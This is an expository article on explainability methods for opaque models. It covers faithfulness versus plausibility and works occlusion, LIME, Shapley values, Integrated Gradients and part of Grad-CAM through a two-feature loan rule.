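# Explainability methods for opaque data-driven models and what their explanations mean

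## What it means to explain an opaque model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain why a computer model produced a particular output. Such explanations are needed for data-driven models, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Lenders use these models to score applicants, and American courts use them to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Often a person can see a model's input and output but cannot tell from the model why one led to the other. Such a model is *opaque*, and many writers call it a black box.

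*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given certain numbers called parameters. Training sets those parameters from earlier data. A linear regression multiplies each input by one parameter and adds up the products, so the parameter for income shows how the prediction changes when income rises. A deep neural network is also a function with parameters, but it sends the input through many layers, each of which multiplies by learned weights and then applies a non-linear transformation.

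### Where opacity comes from

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* notes, and no person can follow them all. A greater difficulty is that the individual weights have no meaning on their own. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a three-layer network in which a high value of one weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on every other element of the model. The inputs still represent things in the world, but the intermediate features that form in the layers during training do not in any obvious way, since nobody specified or labeled them.

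Some models are opaque for legal or commercial reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts both proprietary functions and functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend as black boxes. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that uses more than 130 factors. Outsiders cannot inspect its formula, however simple it may be. Disclosing the formula would remove that kind of opacity, but publishing every weight of a deep network would not help most readers understand it.

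Opacity is a matter of degree. The strictest test of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree fails this test, while a compact neural network may come closer to passing it. Opacity also depends on the user. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) points out that fairly simple models remain opaque to users who lack the background to follow them.

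### Programs that could print their reasoning

Earlier AI programs did not have this problem in the same form. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. Under Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the current goal and the rule that would use the answer. The doctor could also type HOW to see the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or a reminder that the doctor had supplied the fact.

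Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program produced these replies. During a consultation, it stored a tree of the goals it had pursued and recorded which rules had succeeded or failed. The rules drew on only 60 building blocks, each with a template for translating it into English. An explanation could therefore "simply entail printing each rule". Users saw the same rules the program had run, so no second procedure was needed to reconstruct its reasoning from outside.

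Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the first AI systems as easily interpretable. That is a fair description of MYCIN's computation, which its printouts reported exactly. It is less fair once users want more than the computation, because the printouts left out the medical reasons for the rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes how he and his colleagues ran into this when they tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight, but the full printed rule does not give the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also could not explain why it asked one question before another, which often depended only on the order in which somebody had entered the rules.

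### One output, the whole model, the world

The tetracycline rule shows that a request for an explanation can have more than one target. A refused loan applicant wants to know about one output. The lender's auditor wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. An economist may have no interest in the model as such and hope to learn from it why some people fail to repay. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use a notation that keeps these targets apart. Slightly simplified, it reads:

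f ← h ← g

The phenomenon is f, the true function from inputs to outcomes. Training selects the model h from a large set of candidate functions because it approximates f. An explanation method E then derives the explanation g from the model, so that g = E(h), and g approximates h. For the lender, f is how repayment depends on people's finances, h is the scoring model, and g might be a list of numbers showing how much each entry on the application form counted. The applicant asks about h(x) for a single input x, the auditor asks about h across all inputs, and the economist asks about f.

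Each arrow needs its own check. Reliability is the match between the model's predictions and the outcomes of the phenomenon, and faithfulness is the match between the explanation and the model. An explanation can be faithful to an unreliable model, as in a study of chest X-rays by DeGrave and colleagues that Oh and Jin discuss. Deep networks learned to detect a viral respiratory infection and predicted well on held-out images. Heat maps indicated that the predictions depended partly on laterality markers, which show which side of the body is which. To test this, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, and the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The explanation g was therefore faithful to h, but h was a poor guide to f. The markers have nothing to do with the disease, and they correlated with the diagnosis only because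 the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not establish how f itself works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also distinguishes understanding a model from understanding a phenomenon, and notes that critics of explanation methods often judge them only by how well they help people understand the model.

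The applicant's question and the auditor's are harder to separate than the notation suggests. Páez gives the example of a person who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. This person knows why the earth is warming but does not understand the warming. Páez argues that, likewise, understanding a single decision requires some grasp of the model that produced it.

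### The terms, and how authors differ over them

Researchers have never agreed on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Lipton found in 2016 that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and use "explainability" for anything a model does to clarify its workings. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers built it to be readable, and uses "explainable machine learning" for cases where a second model imitates a black box. Other authors treat the words as synonyms. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which interviewed practitioners and researchers, participants in 10 of 15 interviews tied interpretability to a model's internals. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still calls the terminology inconsistent.

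Here "explainability" names the whole field, and an "explanation" is any g, whatever method produced it. "Interpretable" is narrower. An *intrinsically interpretable model* is one whose designers constrained its form so that a person can read its computation, or a defined part of it, as the explanation. A short decision tree is the usual example. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. A post hoc g is separate from h, while in an intrinsically interpretable model g is h itself or a part of it. Rudin wants intrinsically interpretable models used for all high-stakes decisions. *Methods Overview* acknowledges that the boundary between opaque and intrinsically interpretable models is not sharp. A sum of many decision trees normally counts as opaque, but if each tree may split only once, a person can read the sum feature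 by feature.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one output or a few similar ones, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour across all inputs or a whole dataset. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) cautions that a local explanation can give false assurance, because it describes one segment of the model and provides no evidence that the rest is acceptable.

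Explainability methods also differ in the access they need. Some, called model-agnostic, require only the ability to feed in inputs and observe outputs. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* states that by definition they cannot use a model's weights or structure. They work on any model that can be queried, even if its owner does not disclose its internals. Other methods require the weights or the values that the layers compute as an input passes through.

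*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show that an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote and then attached to a model will produce fluent reasons, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees such an explanation attached to a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's actual grounds. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

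An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs in nearly every case and still compute them from different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to account for COMPAS scores, found that race played a part in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Researchers can't observe a model's grounds directly, so they assess faithfulness through indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful and ask whether they are faithful enough for a given use, since any explanation loses something by simplifying.

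Most of these ideas developed around the *task-specific model*, which engineers train on labelled data for one task with fixed inputs and outputs, such as producing a diagnosis from an X-ray. A *general-purpose model*, or foundation model, such as a large language model, learns from broad data, and users adapt it to many tasks by prompting or further training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani and colleagues, warns against assuming that an explanation of one behaviour applies to such a model in general, because a single model can act like many different models. A language model can also write an account of its own output, called a *self-explanation*. With these accounts, it is especially easy to overlook the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one.

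### A loan rule with two conditions

A very small model can show how explanation methods differ. It approves a loan if the applicant has high income or high savings, and otherwise refuses. If we write 1 for high and 0 for low, with income first, the four possible inputs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Income | Savings | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | (1,1) | 1 (approve) |
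| high | low | (1,0) | 1 (approve) |
| low | high | (0,1) | 1 (approve) |
| low | low | (0,0) | 0 (refuse) |

Anyone can work through this rule at a glance, so it is not opaque and passes Lipton's strictest test. We use it so that readers can compare whatever a method returns with a model that has no hidden parts.

The applicant at (1,1) has both high income and high savings, and the model approved the loan. "Because income was high" and "because savings were high" are both true explanations, but neither seems complete. Explanation methods handle this case differently because each replaces the question "why?" with a different, more precise question.

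One family of methods gives each input feature an *attribution*, a number for how much it contributed to one output. A contribution has to be measured against something, so many of these methods need a *baseline*, an input or a distribution of inputs that stands for the feature being absent. For the loan rule, the baseline could be the applicant at (0,0) or the mix of people who applied last year. Choosing a baseline is harder for photographs, because a picture with a grey square where the dog's head was may be an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything in the training data. The loan rule doesn't have this problem because all four possible inputs are ordinary applicants.

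A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. For this applicant, it would describe a change that would have led to a refusal. If the rule had been learned from old loan files, one could also ask which of those files were responsible for it. And if a neural network carried out the rule, a researcher with access to its layers could look for a *concept*, a property that people can name, such as "financially secure", and check whether the approval depended on it.

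These questions may have different answers, even for a model this small. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) propose treating explanations as statistics of a complicated function, and complain that research papers seldom discuss how those statistics relate to the questions people actually have. The mean and median of the same incomes can differ widely without either being wrong, and someone who wants to know what a typical household earns has to decide which one fits the question. Likewise, two methods that disagree about the applicant at (1,1) may both have computed their statistics correctly.

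## Scoring inputs by removing them: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Many methods for explaining opaque models estimate how much a feature contributed to an output by removing the feature and seeing what changes. Their inventors described them in very different terms, but *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 of them into a single scheme. Each method requires a choice of how to remove a feature, which output to observe, and how to summarise the changes.

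Most models cannot run with a missing entry, so the person explaining a model has to decide how to remove an input. One option is to substitute a default value, such as zero for the income in a lender's model or grey for part of a photograph. Another is to try many values from past data and average the outputs. Some methods blur part of an image, but Covert and colleagues point out that blurring does not hide large smooth objects such as mountains, so some of the information still reaches the model. Others retrain the model without the feature, so the explanation draws on several models rather than only the one being explained. Some designers avoid the problem by training a model from the start to handle missing features.

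These methods usually measure the change in the model's prediction for one input, which gives a local explanation. Some measure the change in the model's error instead, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the applicant at (1,1) got the loan and never repaid it. High income counted towards approval, so its score is positive for the prediction but negative for accuracy, because approval was a mistake. Measuring error over a whole dataset gives a global explanation. The permutation test, for example, shuffles the income column among applicants and measures how much worse the predictions become.

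We write v(S) for the model's output when the method keeps the features in the set S and removes the rest. With d features there are 2ᵈ such sets, which is too many to show a reader unless d is small. The loan rule has two features and so four sets. For the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0), v is 0 when both features are removed and 1 for the other three sets. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values summarise these four numbers as different scores.

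### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time, and the feature's score is the resulting drop in output. If N is the set of all features, the score of feature i is

aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion for image networks, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. A program slides a patch across the picture and records how far the score for a label such as "dog" falls at each position. These drops form a map of the image. The method takes little compute because it needs only one run of the model per position, plus one for the unaltered picture.

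For the applicant at (1,1), removing income leaves (0,1), which the model also approves, so income scores 0. Savings scores 0 for the same reason. These scores correctly show that removing either feature alone would not change the output. They don't show that neither feature contributed to the approval, since the model has no other inputs. Covert and colleagues warn that in real data, occlusion can likewise give near-zero scores to every feature in a correlated group, even when the group as a whole matters a great deal.

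One can also start at the baseline and add a single feature i. The score is v({i}) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, and income and savings both get 1. This tests whether a feature was sufficient for the output, whereas occlusion tests whether it was necessary, given the others. When either of two conditions is enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME is based on the idea that even if a model is too complicated to describe as a whole, a simple model may imitate it well enough near one input.

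LIME starts from features that a person can understand, which need not be the ones the model uses. For a text they are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. The program switches off random selections of these features, runs the model on each altered input z and records the output h(z). Each altered input gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets, so that close inputs count for more. The program then looks for the linear model g that minimises

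Σ π(z) × (h(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum over the altered inputs measures how badly g imitates the model. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features in the explanation. Each feature's score is its slope in g.

One example in the LIME paper was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. As with the X-ray networks that relied on laterality markers, good accuracy on held-out data had hidden the fault.

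With only two features, we can skip the sampling and use all four cases of the loan rule. If they have equal weight, the best-fitting linear model is

g = 1/4 + 1/2 × income + 1/2 × savings

Both slopes are 1/2. At (1,1) this g gives 5/4, but the model's output is 1, so g does not exactly reproduce even the output it is meant to explain. The slopes change if we narrow the weighting. Let w be the weight of a case with one feature removed, where the original has weight 1. With ordinary straight-line distance, LIME's formula gives the case with both features removed a weight of w², and each slope is w/(1 + w). With σ = 1, each slope is about 0.27. As σ shrinks further, the slopes approach 0, which is the result occlusion gives.

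Only the neighbourhood has changed, while the model and the applicant have stayed the same. A LIME slope measures how much a feature's presence raises the output, on average, within a neighbourhood the user has chosen. Covert and colleagues prove that the link with occlusion holds in general: if only the original input and the inputs with one feature removed have any weight, LIME's regression without its complexity penalty returns the occlusion scores.

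Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches on and off cannot explain it, because the tone does not belong to any patch. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well g fits the altered inputs and showing the user the result. The slopes also depend partly on which altered inputs the program randomly draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook such uncertainty in LIME's own training.

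### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a sum fairly among the players who earned it together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later treated features as the players and a prediction as the sum to divide. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this and several other methods together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

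To compute a Shapley value, one puts the features in some order, adds them one by one and notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of features that arrive before i gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

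The loan rule's two features, income and savings, can be added in two orders. In either order, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one order, so each contributes 1/2 on average.

Shapley's case for this rule rests on four axioms, and his rule is the only one that satisfies them all:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference between the output and the baseline output.
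- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey give the main steps of the proof, which the loan rule can illustrate. In one simple kind of game, the value is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Inputs outside the group get 0 by the dummy axiom, and the members share the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every other game is a weighted sum of these, so additivity determines its scores. The loan rule is the game for income alone, plus the game for savings alone, minus the game for the two together, so income gets 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

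Occlusion satisfies every Shapley axiom except efficiency. The same is true of equal-weight LIME without a complexity penalty, whose slopes game theorists call Banzhaf values. These slopes equal the Shapley values when there are only two features, so suppose the lender also approves anyone with a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. The Shapley values are then 1/3 each and add up to 1, while the equal-weight LIME slopes are 1/4 each and add up to 3/4. Occlusion still gives each feature a score of 0.

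Lundberg and Lee used a different set of properties, including one they call consistency. It requires that a feature's score not go down when the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more, whatever other features are present. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) found in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that several popular scores for decision trees violated this requirement. They compared two small trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough. The second tree adds extra risk for a cough, yet those scores gave cough less credit in the second tree than in the first.

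The axioms don't guarantee that a Shapley value gives an applicant the information he or she needs. A stricter lender might require both high income and high savings. Sarpong and Commey write this rule as the product of the two inputs and find that at (1,1), with baseline (0,0), the Shapley values are again 1/2 and 1/2. Yet an applicant who lost her savings would keep the loan under the original rule and lose it under the stricter one. Occlusion does distinguish the two rules, scoring both inputs 0 under the original and 1 under the stricter one.

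Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values partly solve this problem by scoring pairs of features separately from single ones. For the original loan rule, income and savings each score 1 and the pair scores −1, because the two overlap. For the strict rule, income and savings each score 0 and the pair scores 1. The explanation is longer, however, because d features have d(d − 1)/2 pairs.

The same paper reports a study of whether people find Shapley values natural. The 34 participants saw a tree in which a patient with both fever and cough had a risk of 80, compared with an average of 20, and were asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which Shapley values also give. This is evidence of plausibility for one symmetric case and has no bearing on faithfulness.

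| Calculation at (1,1), baseline (0,0) | Income | Savings | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Would the output change if only this feature went? |
| Adding one feature to the baseline | 1 | 1 | Would this feature alone change the baseline output? |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much higher is the output with this feature, on average over all four cases? |
| LIME, very narrow weights | near 0 | near 0 | How much higher is it among inputs close to this one? |
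| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | What is this feature's share of the rise from 0 to 1, averaged over both orders? |

All five rows depend on the baseline. If we compare the applicant with someone at (1,0), whom the model also approves, there is no difference in output to divide, and both Shapley values are 0.

### The cost of averaging over every order

An exact Shapley calculation needs v for every set of features. Twenty features form about a million sets, and thirty form about a billion. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features, so most SHAP values come from a shortcut.

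The simplest is to draw orders at random and average over those. The estimate is right on average, and its variance falls in proportion to the number of orders drawn. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead reuses LIME's regression. They proved that its slopes equal the Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and gives each set S the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

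where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear model has to match the output exactly in those two cases. For the loan rule, this forces the two slopes to add up to 1. The remaining cases, with one feature present, both have an output of 1, and the closest a linear model can come to both is with slopes of 1/2 and 1/2. Real models have too many sets, so Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of them and returns an estimate.

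Tree SHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees. A tree tests one feature at each branching point. The calculation follows the applicant's branch if that feature is present, and otherwise follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training examples that went that way. The values are exact only for this way of removing features. Repeating the calculation for every set of features would take time proportional to T × L × 2ᵈ for T trees with up to L end points each and d features. Lundberg and colleagues noticed that one pass through the tree can handle all the sets together if it records at each branch the proportion of sets of each size that would arrive there. The sizes are needed because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. This method takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features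 took 0.08 seconds to explain.

No comparable shortcut is likely for neural networks in general. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that exact calculation is intractable for several kinds of network, even in the simplest case, a single fixed baseline. They also found that, with a fixed baseline, exact values for tree models take polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) when the trees' outputs add up to a number, but are intractable when the trees vote on a category. Deep SHAP, a faster method for networks, approximates Shapley values by passing scores back through the layers under simplifying assumptions.

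### What counts as removing a feature

Users often replace the fixed baseline with an average over past data. They can do this in two ways, and researchers have argued for years about which is right.

In this example, a lender's model uses only income and approves an applicant whenever it is high. In the lender's data, income and savings are always equal, and half the applicants are high in both. We want to explain the approval of an applicant at (1,1), where both are high.

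*Interventional* removal keeps the present features at the applicant's values and fills in the absent ones from all past applicants, whether or not the combination makes sense. *Conditional* removal fills them in only from past applicants who match this one on the features that are present. The average outputs are:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
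| income | 1 | 1 |
| savings | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when savings alone is present. Under interventional removal, knowing that savings are high leaves the expected output at 1/2, because the model ignores savings. Income therefore adds 1/2 in either order, and the Shapley values are 1/2 for income and 0 for savings. Under conditional removal, knowing that savings are high raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because everybody with high savings also has high income. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 1/2, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/4.

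Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed choosing between interventional and conditional Shapley values according to the purpose of the explanation. Interventional values are true to the model, since a feature that the model ignores always gets 0. Conditional values spread credit over every feature that carries the information, which makes them true to the data. A refused applicant wants interventional values. A biologist who uses a model to find out which genes affect a disease wants conditional values, because she has little interest in which of two correlated genes the model happened to use.

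They tested both cases. Using a linear model of default risk trained on records from a lending site, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to the average.

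The gene experiment is more informative because the true answer was known independently of the model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. But when they switched to a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, interventional values did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. A scientist trying to identify the relevant genes may therefore do better to change the model than to compute conditional values.

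*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over indirect influence, in which some researchers want to credit features a model does not use and others call such credit paradoxical. In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received conditional credit because it correlates with the features that were. They suggest that the same effect could expose a model that depends on a sensitive characteristic through correlated features. One problem is that adding body mass index to the list of features to be scored lowered the other features' scores, although the model had not changed.

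Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal on different grounds. They read a model's output as an estimate of the probability of an outcome given the inputs. When some inputs are missing, the output should then be the probability given the remaining ones. They prove that, for a given distribution of data, conditional averaging is the only way to remove inputs that obeys the laws of probability. The proof is convincing if one accepts that reading of the output, but someone who wants to know how a piece of software responds to its inputs doesn't need to accept it.

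The main objection to interventional removal is that it creates off-distribution inputs. To score the income-only model, it pairs high income with low savings, a combination the lender has never seen in an applicant, so training did not determine the model's output there. Four rules fit the lender's data perfectly: approve on income, approve on savings, approve on either, or approve only on both. At (1,1), the conditional values are 1/4 and 1/4 for all four. The interventional values are 1/2 and 0 for the first rule, 0 and 1/2 for the second, and 1/4 and 1/4 for the last two. Conditional values cannot reveal which feature a model uses if two always move together. Interventional values sometimes can, but only by running the model on inputs where nobody has checked it. That is worth doing if the lender might one day meet an applicant with high income and low savings. If such applicants cannot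 exist, part of the score reflects behaviour that will never matter.

Conditional removal avoids those inputs, but it requires estimating how every set of features predicts the rest. One can look for past applicants who match on the present features, though with many features there may be none. The alternative is to train a second model to fill the gaps, but any errors it makes end up in the explanation. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) counts this estimation as a disadvantage compared with interventional values. Conditional values can also be much harder to compute. Marzouk and colleagues show that for a single decision tree and an ordinary dataset, interventional values take polynomial time while conditional values are NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

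*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two versions of Shapley values in a decomposition that separates the model's own use of a feature from the effect of dependence between features. For the income-only model, all the credit that the conditional version gives savings comes from dependence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between versions "a source of controversy" and compares their results on four prediction tasks from US census data.

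The name SHAP does not indicate whether the values are conditional or interventional. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional expectations, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which makes it interventional. According to Marzouk and colleagues, Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP now typically compute interventional values. Tree SHAP's original rule of following both branches was meant to estimate the conditional expectation, but for a tree that tests only income, it gives savings a value of 0 instead of 1/4. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which kind they are.

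## Scoring inputs by tracing gradients and relevance through a network

Anyone with access to a network's weights can score its inputs without removing any of them. A program works backwards from the output, calculating how the numbers at each layer affected the result. One backward pass scores every input, and developers already have the software for it because they train networks in much the same way.

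### Gradients and their noise

The gradient of an output gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe it as a local approximation, because close to the input the network behaves like a linear model with the gradient as its coefficients. Colouring each pixel of a photograph by the size of its gradient gives a heat map, often called a saliency map.

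The loan rule jumps between 0 and 1, so we need a smooth version of it. Let income x and savings y take any value from 0 to 1, and let

f(x, y) = x + y − xy

This agrees with the original rule for all four applicants. Its gradient is (1 − y, 1 − x), which is (0, 0) at (1, 1). The output has saturated there, so slightly lowering either income or savings while the other stays high makes no difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a basic fault in an attribution, because a feature can be responsible for the whole difference from the baseline and still score 0.

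A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. At (1,1) the product is still 0. The variant also gives every feature with the value 0 a score of 0, so if black pixels have that value, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

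That example comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, whose main concern was that gradient maps of photographs look speckled. They changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and found that the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply, although the network still classified the image correctly. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps:

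SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient at (x + noise)

Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed little. Because nobody knows what a correct map looks like, Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye. They found the smoothed maps more coherent, which is evidence that the maps are plausible. The speckle might still accurately reflect how the network works, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the question as unsettled.

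Sarpong and Commey point out that the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a different model, whose output at each point is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that point. This holds only if positive and negative gradients can cancel. At (1,1) in the loan rule they cancel, and the average stays at 0. If a program drops the signs before averaging, both features get a positive score that depends only on how much noise the user added.

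### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores satisfy Shapley's efficiency axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

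Σ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The sum of the integrands is the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change.

For the applicant at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the line passes through the points (α, α), where both gradients are 1 − α. The integral of 1 − α from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so income and savings each score 1/2. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. If it uses 20 steps and takes the gradient at the end of each, both scores are 0.475. They add up to 0.95 instead of 1, so the user can tell that more steps would help.

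The baseline matters as much as it did for Shapley values. The applicant at (1,1) scores only 1/8 for each input when the baseline is a middling applicant at (1/2, 1/2), for whom f is already 3/4. The choice of baseline can also make a score negative. An applicant at (1,0) scores 1 for income and 0 for savings against a baseline of (0,0). Against (0,1), the scores are 1/2 and −1/2, because the applicant has higher income than the baseline but lower savings.

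For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects. But the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ then gives every black pixel a score of 0, so the explanation again omits the black ball. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives such as a blurred copy of the photograph or an average over many training examples. They also note that the straight line from an all-zero baseline can pass through inputs unlike the training data.

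Other paths from baseline to input also give complete scores. Raising income first and then savings gives income a score of 1 and savings a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores. Averaging the scores over all paths that change one feature at a time gives Shapley values. These match the Integrated Gradients scores on the loan rule, but the two methods don't always agree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from (0,0) to (1,3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

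The scores can expose faults in a network. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required, the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to find a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms. But Integrated Gradients has the same limitation as Shapley values. Under the stricter lender's rule, f = xy, both features again score 1/2 at (1,1). Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not address interactions between features or the network's logic.

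### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly a pattern appears at each position. In the last convolutional layer the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their rough location. To explain the score for a class such as "dog", the program does the following:

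1. It runs the image through the network and keeps the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
2. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map.
3. It averages these gradients over each map, which gives the map a single weight αₖ.
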